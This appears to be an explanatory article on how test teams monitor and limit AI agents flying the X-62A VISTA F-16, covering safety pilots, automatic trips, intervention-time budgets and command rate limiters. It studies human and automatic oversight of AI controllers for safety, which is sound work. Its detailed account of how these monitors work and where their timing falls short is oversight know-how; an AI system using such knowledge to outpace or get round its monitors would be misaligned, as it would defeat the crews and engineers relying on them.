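# Monitoring and limiting an AI pilot's control inputs in combat aircraft flown with a safety pilot

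## The aircraft, the AI agent and the safety pilot

Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let AI agents fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Each agent is a computer program, usually a neural network, that reads the aircraft's state many times a second and outputs flight commands, such as how fast to roll and how hard to pull. A human safety pilot aboard can switch the agent off at any moment. Engineers also restrict what the agent may command and install monitors that disengage it automatically.

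Test teams monitor and limit the AI agent's control inputs because a fighter responds so quickly and the agent can act faster than a person. The methods that keep the aircraft safe come partly from flight-test practice in the 1990s and partly from control theory that first flew on a full-size aeroplane only in 2024.

### Control surfaces, fly-by-wire and the flight envelope

An aircraft turns by moving its control surfaces, which are parts of the wing and tail. On an F-16, the horizontal tail pitches the nose up or down, the flaperons along the back edge of the wing roll the aircraft, and the rudder on the fin swings the nose left or right. Each surface changes the aerodynamic force on its part of the airframe, and the resulting imbalance rotates the whole aircraft.

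The F-16 is fly-by-wire, so its stick has no mechanical link to these surfaces. The stick sends an electrical signal to a flight-control computer, which treats it as a request. The computer compares the request with the motion that the sensors measure, then commands hydraulic actuators to move each surface by a set amount. It can therefore reduce a request that would overstress the aircraft. Because the request is only a signal, a second computer can supply it in place of the stick, so an AI agent can fly the jet without anything touching the controls.

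Load factor is lift divided by weight, $n = L/W$. In level flight it is 1. At a load factor of 5 the crew feel five times their normal weight, and pilots say that they are pulling 5 g. Turning is what drives it up. In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$ the vertical part of the lift still has to carry the weight, so

$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}, \qquad R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the turn, $V$ the airspeed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use both relations to design a turn for the X-62A. With illustrative numbers, an aircraft at 250 metres per second (about 560 mph) banked at 60 degrees pulls 2 g and turns with a radius of 3.7 km. Banked at 78.5 degrees it pulls 5 g and turns within 1.3 km. Tight turns win dogfights, so a controller built to win them will keep pushing towards high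 load factors, which strain the structure and can make the crew lose consciousness.

The flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, load factor and attitude in which the crew may fly the aircraft. Test teams often set a smaller envelope within it. For separate tests in September 2024, Singletary and colleagues kept the X-62A between 0.2 and 4 g and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, both well within an F-16's limits.

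### The X-62A VISTA

VISTA stands for Variable Stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, though the wording varies slightly between sources. Only one exists. It is an F-16D that first flew in its modified form in April 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's fact sheet *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*.

Its original purpose was to imitate other aircraft in flight. When an evaluation pilot moves a stick, the variable stability system, a set of computers separate from the F-16's own, calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond and makes the F-16 respond the same way. Before planned tests for the F-22 fighter, Warwick wrote in Flight International that one of the added computers would hold the F-22's control laws (the rules that turn a pilot's request into surface movement) and drive the F-16's flight-control system. *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), by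 Calspan, the engineering firm that supported the aircraft, lists the Joint Strike Fighter, India's Light Combat Aircraft and NASA's X-38 among the other designs the F-16 imitated.

The Air Force Test Pilot School took over the aircraft in 2001, when it was on its way to storage, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023). In the U.S. Air Force's *X62A Vista*, the school's chief test pilot, William Gray, says the jet has let almost a thousand students and staff practise on aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities".

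The aircraft does not depend on the experimental control law to fly safely. If the experimental code is bad, the variable stability system disengages and the ordinary F-16 controls take over. Calspan describes the simulation system as not "safety-of-flight critical", so engineers can change it quickly, without the long verification that flight software normally requires.

The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A in June 2021 and then rebuilt much of its computing. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million on the work. Engineers replaced the variable stability system (which the school calls the VISTA Simulation System) and added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). SACS is a Lockheed Martin architecture that hosts agents from different developers and passes their commands towards the flight controls. According to Calspan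 (2022), the new variable stability system first flew on 20 September 2022 and runs alongside the original flight-control computer rather than replacing it.

The team also kept the safety trips, automatic disengagements that date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The team used early flights after the upgrade to confirm that the new equipment had not broken any existing functions.

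So an AI agent takes the place of an experimental control law, and the same safeguards contain it. This allows faster development and testing. On 9 December 2022, two different AI systems flew the aircraft less than two hours apart. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would be hard to match if each change had to pass full verification first.

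Gray told The Air Current that all of these flight tests were rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The operator assigned that rating itself, and it depends on the protections around the agents, since Gray calls the agents themselves "completely unproven".

The precedent is also imperfect. In the simulation work, a human in the front seat usually supplied the commands, however strange the control law that processed them. An AI agent replaces that human too. A monitor's good record with humans flying under bad control laws therefore does not show that it can cope with a controller able to reverse its commands at every time step.

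### How reinforcement learning produces an agent

The agents that fought the first dogfights came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. Its stated aim is trusted, human-level autonomy for air combat, with dogfighting as the test problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that the programme chose dogfighting because pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they move on to more complicated missions.

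In August 2020 the programme's AlphaDogfight Trials matched agents against each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) flew agents on the real X-62A in December 2022. The programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft to move to the X-62A. The Test Pilot School owned and flew the jet, and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a parallel programme on it with its own agents.

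ACE has since led to a group of converted F-16s called VENOM, in which a pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). The X-62A is still used for this work. In April 2026 it flew with an outside developer's agent and with additional safety rules under test, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step $t$ the network receives the aircraft's state $s_t$ (attitude, speed, where the opponent is) and puts out an action $a_t$. A simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward $r_t$, positive for something like getting behind the opponent and negative for something like hitting the ground. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, to raise the expected total

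$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step of the engagement and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The ACE agents went through "billions" of simulations, programme manager Ryan Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The actions need not be surface movements. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained this way flies a simulated X-62A by commanding engine power, roll rate and load factor, and the aircraft's own systems track those commands.

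Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour as rules that an engineer could read, and there are too many situations to test them all. The simplified model of the X-62A in Singletary and colleagues' paper has eight state variables and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. If a tester split each variable into just 100 values, there would be $10^{16}$ combinations. Checking a million of them per second would take more than 300 years, even without including an opponent. The tester would still know nothing for certain about the states between those values. Checking each command separately is not enough either, because each command changes the state in which the next one is given, and a series of individually harmless commands can end in a dive.

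Kohler calls the agents non-deterministic, but randomness is probably not the main obstacle to checking them. A trained network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input every time and still be impossible to check exhaustively.

Another weakness of simulation is that an agent learns only what the simulator and the reward contain. Hefron said the early ACE simulations included no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by exceeding its structural limits, and developers added them before the live flights. He told Breaking Defense that the first flights, in December 2022, showed some differences from the simulated results, but none were major. Kohler writes that aviation had historically prohibited machine learning in such roles because of high risk and a "lack of independent control". A safety pilot who can disengage the agent independently meets at least the second objection.

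### The safety pilot

The safety pilot is in command of the aircraft throughout the flight. In a typical 2022 test described by Breaking Defense, the safety pilot flew to the right altitude and speed and engaged the simulation. The other crew member then loaded an agent from a tablet, and the agent took control at the push of a button. The safety pilot watched and could at any point shut off all the experimental systems and return to the normal F-16 controls. Only three people were qualified as safety pilots at the time.

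In the X-62A, the safety pilot sits in the back, whereas the pilot in command of an ordinary two-seat F-16 sits in front. Calspan states that engineers moved all the pilot-in-command controls and displays to the rear cockpit for the in-flight simulation work, and FlightGlobal also puts the evaluation pilot in front and the safety pilot behind.

The first AI flights, in December 2022, kept that layout. A specially trained F-16 instructor pilot took the rear seat. The front seat, which requires no flying qualification, typically went to a flight engineer or someone overseeing the agent. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in May 2024, he sat in front as a passenger, with the safety pilot behind him (U.S. Air Force, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). D'Urso (2026) names one crew from the April 2026 flights in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled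 Intercepts with IRST Pod* but doesn't say who sat where, so it is only a fair presumption that the safety pilot was in the rear seat on those flights.

The safety pilot's role has changed more than where the pilot sits. In 2005, Calspan presented the pilot as the main protection and an automatic monitor as the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight test of a neural-network controller, relies on automatic supervision to avoid collisions and makes the human "the last line of safety". That order makes sense if the agent can create a danger before the pilot recognises it, but it also means the pilot may be able to act only after the automatic protections have failed.

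### Four protections

Four protections stand between an agent's bad command and a damaged aircraft, though a given test need not use all of them:

- Command limits cap how large the agent's commands may be and how fast they may change.
- A safety filter alters an unsafe command and leaves the agent engaged.
- Safety trips disengage the agent when a monitored quantity, such as load factor, reaches its threshold.
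- The safety pilot can disengage the agent at any time, including for reasons that no engineer thought to program.

The filter is the newest of these protections on the X-62A, and in the September 2024 flights by Singletary and colleagues it acted on a human pilot's commands rather than an agent's. The safety pilot is the only protection limited by human reaction time, so the faster a bad command can bring the aircraft to a limit, the more the automatic protections must do alone.

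## Working out how much time there is to intervene

A protection helps only if it acts before the aircraft reaches a limit. Test teams can check this by comparing the time that an intervention takes with the time that the aircraft allows:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transfer}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{limit}}$$

The right-hand side is the time from the start of the bad command until load factor, altitude or another monitored quantity would reach its limit if nobody intervened. On the left, detection ends when a monitor or a pilot notices the problem, and decision ends with the choice to disengage the agent. Transfer is the delay before the ordinary F-16 controls take over. Recovery ends when the quantity stops moving towards its limit, because the danger has then passed. Getting back to level flight may take much longer.

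An automatic trip adds almost no decision time, because engineers decided on the ground what threshold would trigger it. The aircraft still needs time to recover. Gray told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly get better.

### How fast the surfaces and the aircraft respond

The control surface has to move before the aircraft responds. Several published F-16 simulations take their surface limits from a 1979 NASA model, built from wind-tunnel tests of the F-16 and reported in *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane* (TP-1538). *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) attributes the limits below to that model, and *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) uses the same values. The times in the last two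 columns are angle divided by rate.

| Surface | Maximum deflection | Maximum rate | Centre to full deflection | One extreme to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal tail | ±25° | 60° per second | 0.42 s | 0.83 s |
| Flaperons (as ailerons) | ±21.5° | 80° per second | 0.27 s | 0.54 s |
| Rudder | ±30° | 120° per second | 0.25 s | 0.50 s |

The model also gives each actuator a short lag, with a time constant of 0.0495 seconds, so a surface slows as it approaches its target. After 0.42 seconds the tail has reached about 24 degrees rather than 25. The X-62A's actuators may differ somewhat from the model's. Full deflection takes the longest. A hard pull at high speed needs much less deflection, and the tail can cover most of a five-degree movement in a tenth of a second.

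The rest of the delay comes from the aircraft itself. The tail pushes the nose up, the wing meets the air at a steeper angle (the angle of attack), and lift grows. A first-order model puts all of this into one number, the time constant $T$. It assumes that the load factor $N$ approaches the commanded value $u$ at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, $dN/dt = (u - N)/T$. Starting from $N_0$, the load factor is then

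$$N(t) = N_0 + (u - N_0)\left(1 - e^{-t/T}\right),$$

and it reaches a limit $N_{\text{lim}}$ after

$$t_{\text{limit}} = T \ln\frac{u - N_0}{u - N_{\text{lim}}}.$$

For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight at 1 g receives a sudden command for 9 g, with a test limit of 7 g and a time constant of 0.5 seconds. The aircraft passes 7 g after $0.5\ln(8/2) = 0.69$ seconds. Half of that time has gone when it passes 5 g at 0.35 seconds, a load a pilot would still expect in a hard turn. If the agent is already turning at 4 g when it gives the command, the aircraft reaches the limit in only 0.46 seconds. In this model, a command for 7 g or less never crosses the limit, however suddenly it arrives.

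Half a second is a reasonable guess for $T$. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given $H_2/H_{\infty}$ Performance with Full-State Feedback* (2024) gives a linear model of the F-16 flying at 900 feet per second at an altitude of 10,000 feet. The pitching part of that model has eigenvalues (the numbers that set how quickly a motion grows or dies away) of $-1.72 \pm 2.07i$. A pitching disturbance therefore decays with a time constant of $1/1.72$, or 0.58 seconds.

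Unlike the first-order model, the linear model accounts for the aircraft continuing to rotate for a moment after the command ends. The rough calculation here assumes that load factor follows the angle of attack, that the tail moves instantly and that the flight-control computer does not interfere. With the same 9 g command, the aircraft now passes 7 g after 0.73 seconds. If a monitor withdraws the command at 0.5 seconds, when the aircraft is at 4.9 g, the load still climbs to 5.8 g over the next 0.2 seconds. To keep the peak below 7 g, the monitor has to withdraw the command within about 0.65 seconds, including the time for detection, decision and transfer.

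### How quickly a person can take over

In a laboratory, an alert person waiting to press a single button when a light comes on usually responds in about a quarter of a second. The safety pilot has a harder job because a dogfighting agent is meant to pull hard. The first few tenths of a second of a dangerous pull feel like the start of a good one, and the pilot has to tell them apart before acting.

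Civil certification gives figures for this kind of task, but they are planning assumptions for airliner autopilots, not measurements of fighter pilots. Under the US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, an autopilot malfunction may not put hazardous loads on the aircraft, assuming that the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, quantifies that period by treating recognition and reaction separately.

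A hardover, in which a control quickly moves to full displacement, is the failure closest to a violent agent command. The guidance normally sets the time a pilot needs to recognise a hardover at one second or more, and a manufacturer that claims less has to justify it. Reaction time adds three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, or one second in manoeuvring flight or on approach. A pilot in cruise therefore starts to recover the aircraft about four seconds after the failure, and a pilot who is manoeuvring starts after about two.

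In the first-order example, the aircraft reaches 7.9 g after one second and almost 8.9 g after two. The pilot would still be recognising the problem when the load factor passed 7 g.

The guidance assumes no reaction delay for a pilot who is steering by hand through the autopilot, perhaps the nearest civil equivalent to a safety pilot who expects trouble and has a hand beside the stick. It still allows one second for recognition, which is already too long. A test crew may recognise a problem sooner than that, since the guidance is written for a pilot who cannot see outside, whereas test crews fly in daylight and know which manoeuvre is coming. But the stick does not necessarily move when the agent gives a command, so the pilot may get no clue from it.

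Suppose an alert safety pilot takes 0.4 seconds to detect the problem and 0.2 seconds to decide, and that operating the switch and transferring control take another 0.1. The total of 0.7 seconds just misses the 0.65-second deadline. A surprised pilot who needs one second more would take over with the aircraft close to 9 g. An automatic monitor that triggers at 5 g and takes 0.1 seconds to transfer control would withdraw the command at about 0.61 seconds, only about 0.04 seconds before the deadline.

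High g slows every human step. At 7 g, a forearm and hand weighing two kilograms feel like 14 kilograms. If the pilot is unconscious, the decision time in the inequality has no upper bound. Singletary and colleagues call ground collision the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and they consider automatic ground-collision avoidance especially important for military jets, partly because pilots can black out or become disoriented. The automatic system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* describes one such recovery and counts it as the system's fourth confirmed rescue.

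A pilot can also respond quickly but wrongly. In simulator trials with a light aircraft, some pilots responded to autopilot malfunctions in ways that risked overstressing the airframe or becoming disoriented. A realistic time budget should therefore include time for the pilot to correct a first mistake.

The certification delays date back to at least 1968, when that year's edition of the FAA's *AC 25.1329* used three seconds for normal flight and one second for low approaches. It described both as reasonable if measured from when the pilot recognised the malfunction, and noted that the rules specified nothing for turning flight. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, GAMA (2023), a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, included pilot response time among twelve topics for its recommendations on flight-deck design and certification. The civil figures may change, but a revision seems unlikely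 to make them short enough for the overload case.

A safety pilot who misses the deadline can still help if the test limit is set below what the aircraft can withstand. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the margin between the test envelope and the F-16's full envelope gives the safety pilot room to recover after a test crosses its boundary. In its example, the F-16 can withstand 9 g and the test limit is 2 g lower, so a pilot who is too late to prevent an overshoot could still end it before the aircraft reaches 9 g. A larger margin leaves a smaller envelope in which to test the agent.

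### Whether the agent could fly at human speed

Another option is to slow the agent down until a person can keep up with it. If that worked, the safety pilot could remain the main protection and the automatic monitors would matter less.

Engineers cannot slow the control surfaces to give the safety pilot more time to react without weakening the system that keeps the aircraft flyable. The F-16's designers gave it relaxed static stability to make it more agile, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so without help from its computer the aircraft does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. The flight-control system supplies the missing stability by moving the surfaces, even when nobody is asking for a manoeuvre.

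The cap would have to apply to the agent's commands instead. Suppose a team wants the load factor to take at least two seconds to go from 1 g to 7 g, matching the civil delay for a pilot who is manoeuvring. In the first-order model, the agent's command could then rise by no more than about 4 g per second. Matching the four-second cruise delay would lower the cap to about 1.7 g per second. Both caps are optimistic because they leave no time for transfer of control or recovery.

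An aircraft that has to pull from 1 g to 5 g to avoid something ahead illustrates the drawback. The table shows how far the pull moves the aircraft from its original path in two seconds, again with a time constant of 0.5 seconds.

| Cap on the agent's command | Time to 7 g in the overload case | Distance moved in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 s | 49 m |
| 4 g per second | 2 s | 26 m |
| 1.7 g per second | 4 s | 12 m |

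With the tightest cap, the aircraft has moved less than its own length. An agent flying like this would lose most dogfights, which defeats the purpose of testing it. It would also be worse at avoiding collisions. A team could cap only increases in load factor and leave decreases uncapped, but the evasive pull would still be slow. These figures also leave out the problems a rate cap can cause in the agent's feedback loop.

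The phrase "human speed" is also misleading, because people can make control inputs much faster than they can catch someone else's mistakes. A pilot at the controls can command 9 g in a fraction of a second, but that pilot knows the pull is coming, braces for it and has a reason for it. The safety pilot has to notice and undo a decision the agent made, and so needs the agent to change its inputs much more slowly than a human pilot can.

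Capping the size of a command usually makes more sense than capping how fast it can change. If a limiter holds the agent to 4 g, the upper limit in the September 2024 tests, no command can take the load factor to 7 g in the first-order model. This also reduces agility, since a level turn at 250 metres per second has a radius of 1.6 km at 4 g, compared with 0.9 km at 7 g. But the cap doesn't slow the agent's entry into the turn, and nobody has to react within two-thirds of a second.

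A slow agent is still reasonable for tasks that need little agility, such as holding a loose formation or flying along a corridor. It can also suit early tests, where the team may care more about having time to watch than about performance. For close combat, however, a cap tight enough for a person to catch an overload removes the behaviour the team wants to test.

### Which hazards leave time for a person

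Other hazards develop over very different timescales. In the illustrative cases below, the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, except in the row on loss of directional control.

| Hazard | Time available | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Command for 9 g from level flight, 7 g limit | 0.7 s | Automatic |
| Loss of directional control at 30° angle of attack | Deviation doubles every 2.2 s | Automatic |
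| 45° dive, halfway down a 4,000-foot test band | 0.1 s | Automatic |
| Another aircraft head-on, 1,200 m outside the minimum separation | 2.4 s | Automatic |
| Airspace boundary 10 km ahead, 2 g turn | 25 s | Safety pilot |
| Another aircraft closing at 20 m/s, 1,200 m outside the minimum separation | 60 s | Safety pilot |

The aircraft has to begin turning at least one turn radius before it reaches the boundary. The 2 g turn worked out earlier has a radius of 3.7 km, so if the boundary is 10 km ahead, the remaining 6.3 km gives the pilot 25 seconds. That is enough time to notice, ask the crew member in front what the agent is doing, and take over calmly. If the team placed the boundary only 5 km ahead, the pilot would have about five seconds, little more than the civil delay for cruise.

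The dive looks similar but is much less forgiving. An aircraft that descends at an angle $\gamma$ and pulls out at a steady load factor $n$, without changing speed, loses a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}.$$

A 4 g pull-out from a 45-degree dive loses about 590 metres. The altitude band from the September 2024 tests is about 1,220 metres deep, so an aircraft halfway down it has 610 metres left. If it is sinking at 177 metres per second, it has to start the pull-out within about a tenth of a second, even though it is still well inside every limit. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about a wingman that is at a permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast to stop. The right-hand side of the inequality should therefore end at the last moment when a recovery still works, which may come long before the aircraft reaches a limit.

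Departure from controlled flight, in which the aircraft stops following its controls, is less clear-cut. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) models an F-16 without stabilising control at a 30-degree angle of attack and 230 feet per second. One of the model's eigenvalues is positive, at $+0.316$, so the motion grows, with a time constant of about three seconds. A one-degree deviation would take more than six seconds to reach eight degrees. On those figures alone, an alert pilot might well have time to act.

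It is still worth automating the protection, because a one-degree deviation is easy to miss while an agent is manoeuvring. The calculation also assumes that no control inputs are making the deviation worse, and an agent's might. Other departures can begin in the manoeuvres that a dogfighting agent is likely to try. In the simulations reported in *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, the F-16 with its basic control system resisted the classic yaw departure. But rapid, large rolls at low airspeed could make it lose control in pitch, because the rolling motion drives the pitching. It could also settle into a deep stall that was hard to escape. NASA's researchers changed the control system, which greatly reduced the pitch departures and provided a reliable way out of the deep stall. A hard recovery lengthens the left-hand side of the inequality, so it is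 safer to keep the agent out of the conditions that lead to one.

The danger from another aircraft depends on how fast it is approaching, and test teams have divided the work between people and machines accordingly. In Have Raider, an earlier Test Pilot School project that used VISTA to test automatic joining of a formation, the collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted. Hobbs and colleagues report that the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. Their own plan makes an automatic filter the main protection against hitting the lead aircraft or crossing airspace boundaries. If unrelated traffic comes close, the safety pilot takes control until it has moved away. Both choices are sensible because traffic that the crew can see from a distance usually leaves time for judgement, whereas a neural network flying close to its leader may not.

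People may fail to notice slow hazards. The FAA guidance warns that an airliner's sideways drift in cruise "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless a bank-angle alert sounds. A safety pilot watching an agent's manoeuvres can miss a boundary in the same way, and notice it only after most of the 25 seconds have passed. For these hazards, an early alert probably helps more than a faster way to disengage the agent.

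## Limiting how fast the agent's commands can change

A rate cap tight enough to let a person catch an overload would leave the agent too sluggish to dogfight. A looser cap is still useful because it stops a glitch in the agent's output from causing a violent jerk and leaves the actuators some speed in reserve to keep the aircraft stable. But a badly chosen cap can make the aircraft oscillate. Both the benefit and the harm depend partly on where engineers place the cap between the agent and the control surfaces.

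### From the agent to the control surfaces

On the X-62A, several layers of software separate the agent from the actuators. Singletary and colleagues describe the route their own controller's commands took in September 2024, when they connected it to the aircraft through SACS, the system that also hosts agents:

1. SACS sends the aircraft's state to the controller, which returns a load factor and a roll rate.
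2. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate. The roll rate needs no conversion.
3. Lower layers of software work out how far the tail, flaperons and rudder must move to produce those rates.
4. The actuators move the surfaces, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

The lower layers include the variable stability system. The rebuilt aircraft also has Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm, which does the jet's original job of imitating other aircraft. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, a February 2023 company release carried by ASDNews, describes the algorithm as integrated with SACS. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, the new algorithm lets the jet simulate any aircraft, presumably within what an F-16's control surfaces and engine can reproduce. An agent built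 for a future drone could therefore fly something that handles like that drone.

The last stage before the actuators predates the jet's rebuild. *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) shows the variable stability system sending five actuator commands to the F-16's digital flight-control computer. The pilot's disengage control and the automatic monitors act in that computer, alongside the F-16's own control laws. The rebuilt jet seems to keep this arrangement, since Calspan says the aircraft can disengage the variable stability system if it detects unsafe commands.

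Engineers could put a rate limiter directly after the agent, where it would act on load factor and roll rate commands, or further downstream, where it would act on surface deflections. For a 2001 flight test, engineers programmed the variable stability system to do the latter, capping the simulated surface rate at 60, 45, 30 or 15 degrees per second before the signal reached the real actuators. *Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)* (Johnson, 2002) reports measured rates of 60, 43, 31 and 15 degrees per second.

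### Choosing what the agent commands

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that every ACE team had to use a fixed set of observations and actions during the build-up to flight. The choice of actions determines how much of the flying the agent has to learn and how much is left to control laws that already work.

| The agent commands | What existing control laws still do |
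|---|---|
| Surface deflections | Nothing, unless engineers add a separate stabilising loop |
| Pitch rate and roll rate | Stabilise the aircraft and coordinate the surfaces |
| Load factor and roll rate | The same, and convert load factor into pitch rate |
| Direction and speed of flight | The same, and choose the manoeuvre |

Controlling the surfaces directly would give the agent the most freedom but also the most ways to fail, since it would have to stabilise the aircraft as well as fight. In Johnson's least stable test configuration, without stabilising feedback, a pitch deviation doubled in about half a second. An agent that updates 20 times a second would get about ten updates in that time, and any delay or rate limiter on its output would be part of the feedback loop that stabilises the aircraft.

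Commanding pitch rate removes this burden, but a cap on pitch rate is a poor way to cap g. In Singletary and colleagues' simplified model, an aircraft with its wings level pitches at

$$\dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}\,(n - \cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the pitch angle and $n$ the load factor. At 250 metres per second, starting from level flight, a pitch rate of 9 degrees per second corresponds to 5 g. The same pitch rate corresponds to 3 g at 125 metres per second and 6.6 g at 350. A fixed cap would either overload the aircraft at high speed or hobble it at low speed.

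If the agent commands load factor, the cap applies directly to the quantity that matters. The September 2024 flights held the aircraft close to its g limits this way. The drawback is that the agent can do only what the control laws allow, so it cannot, for example, discover an unusual use of the rudder that would win a fight. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for a first generation of agents flying with people aboard.

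*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* tests a still higher-level safety layer in simulation. The layer only commands the aircraft's direction and speed, and leaves its tracking controller unchanged. This is simpler to build, but the commanded velocity was hard to tune. Tracking it also took larger control inputs than a method that used a model of the aircraft did, so a high-level command can still produce rough control.

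For the same reason, engineers have to monitor the control surfaces even when the agent never commands them. When the same paper's neural network flew a simulated X-62A, the simulator monitored surface deflections and their rates, among other quantities, and ended the run if any of them went outside its limits.

### How a rate limiter works

A rate limiter needs one stored number, the command it passed on last time. Let $a_k$ be the agent's command at step $k$, $u_k$ the command that goes on to the aircraft, $R$ the maximum rate and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. Then

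$$u_k = u_{k-1} + \max\bigl(-R\,\Delta t,\ \min(R\,\Delta t,\ a_k - u_{k-1})\bigr).$$

If the agent's command is within $R\,\Delta t$ of the stored value, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the output moves towards the command by $R\,\Delta t$. For example, a limit of 10 g per second with 20 updates a second allows a change of up to 0.5 g per step. In this example, the aircraft starts at 1 g.

| Step | Agent's command | Command passed on |
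|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 g | 1.5 g |
| 2 | 3.0 g | 2.0 g |
| 3 | 3.0 g | 2.5 g |
| 4 | 1.0 g | 2.0 g |
| 5 | 1.0 g | 1.5 g |
| 6 | 1.0 g | 1.0 g |
| 7 | 3.0 g | 1.5 g |
| 8 | 1.0 g | 1.0 g |

The limiter is meant to smooth out jumps like the one in steps 7 and 8, where the agent's command jumps up by 2 g and straight back down. It reduces this to a ripple of 0.5 g. The drawback is that it also delays changes the agent intends to make. In step 4 the agent switches to commanding 1 g, but the aircraft still receives a command for 2 g and doesn't get the 1 g command until two steps later.

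This cap also slightly delays an overload. In the first-order model used earlier, a sudden command for 9 g takes the aircraft past 7 g after 1.15 seconds instead of 0.69. That is still too little time for a surprised pilot to respond, but it gives an automatic monitor longer to do so.

When the agent takes control, the limiter's stored value must match what the aircraft is already doing. If it starts at 1 g while the aircraft is turning at 4 g, the limiter will unload the aircraft abruptly, causing the kind of jerk it is meant to prevent. The software must also check that the agent's output is a real number, because a fault can produce "not a number", a value that passes through the minimum and maximum functions unchanged in some programming languages.

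### How a limiter can start an oscillation

The delay at step 4 becomes dangerous when the agent is repeatedly correcting an error. Suppose a command to the horizontal tail follows a sine wave that swings 10 degrees either side of centre at 12 radians per second, or about two cycles a second. Its peak rate of change is $10 \times 12 = 120$ degrees per second. A limit of 60 degrees per second allows half that rate.

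The output then always climbs or falls at its maximum rate, so it becomes a triangle wave. A quarter of a cycle lasts 0.131 seconds, in which the output travels 7.85 degrees, the amplitude of the triangle wave. The output reverses when it meets the falling sine wave, where $10\sin\omega t = 7.85$. This happens 128 degrees into the cycle, whereas the sine wave peaks at 90 degrees, so the output lags by 38 degrees of the cycle, or 56 milliseconds.

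Control engineers summarise this with a describing function, which compares the input with the part of the output at the same frequency. For a triangle wave that part is $8/\pi^2$ of the height, here 6.4 degrees, so the gain is 0.64. For a sine wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$,

$$\text{lag} = \arccos\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{4R}{\pi A\omega},$$

as long as $A\omega$ is at least about $1.86R$, so that the limiter is saturated throughout the cycle. Both depend on the size of the command:

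| Swing either side of centre, at 12 rad/s | Lag | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0° | 1 |
| 10° | 38° | 0.64 |
| 20° | 67° | 0.32 |

A controller that responds to a sluggish aircraft with larger commands makes it more sluggish. Engineers often design a feedback loop to tolerate about 45 degrees of extra lag before it oscillates, and a 10-degree swing in the command can add enough lag under a rate limit to use up most of that margin. The rate limit also lowers the gain, which helps in some loops because weaker corrections are less likely to overshoot, but in an aircraft that depends on feedback for its stability, weak corrections can be just as dangerous as late ones.

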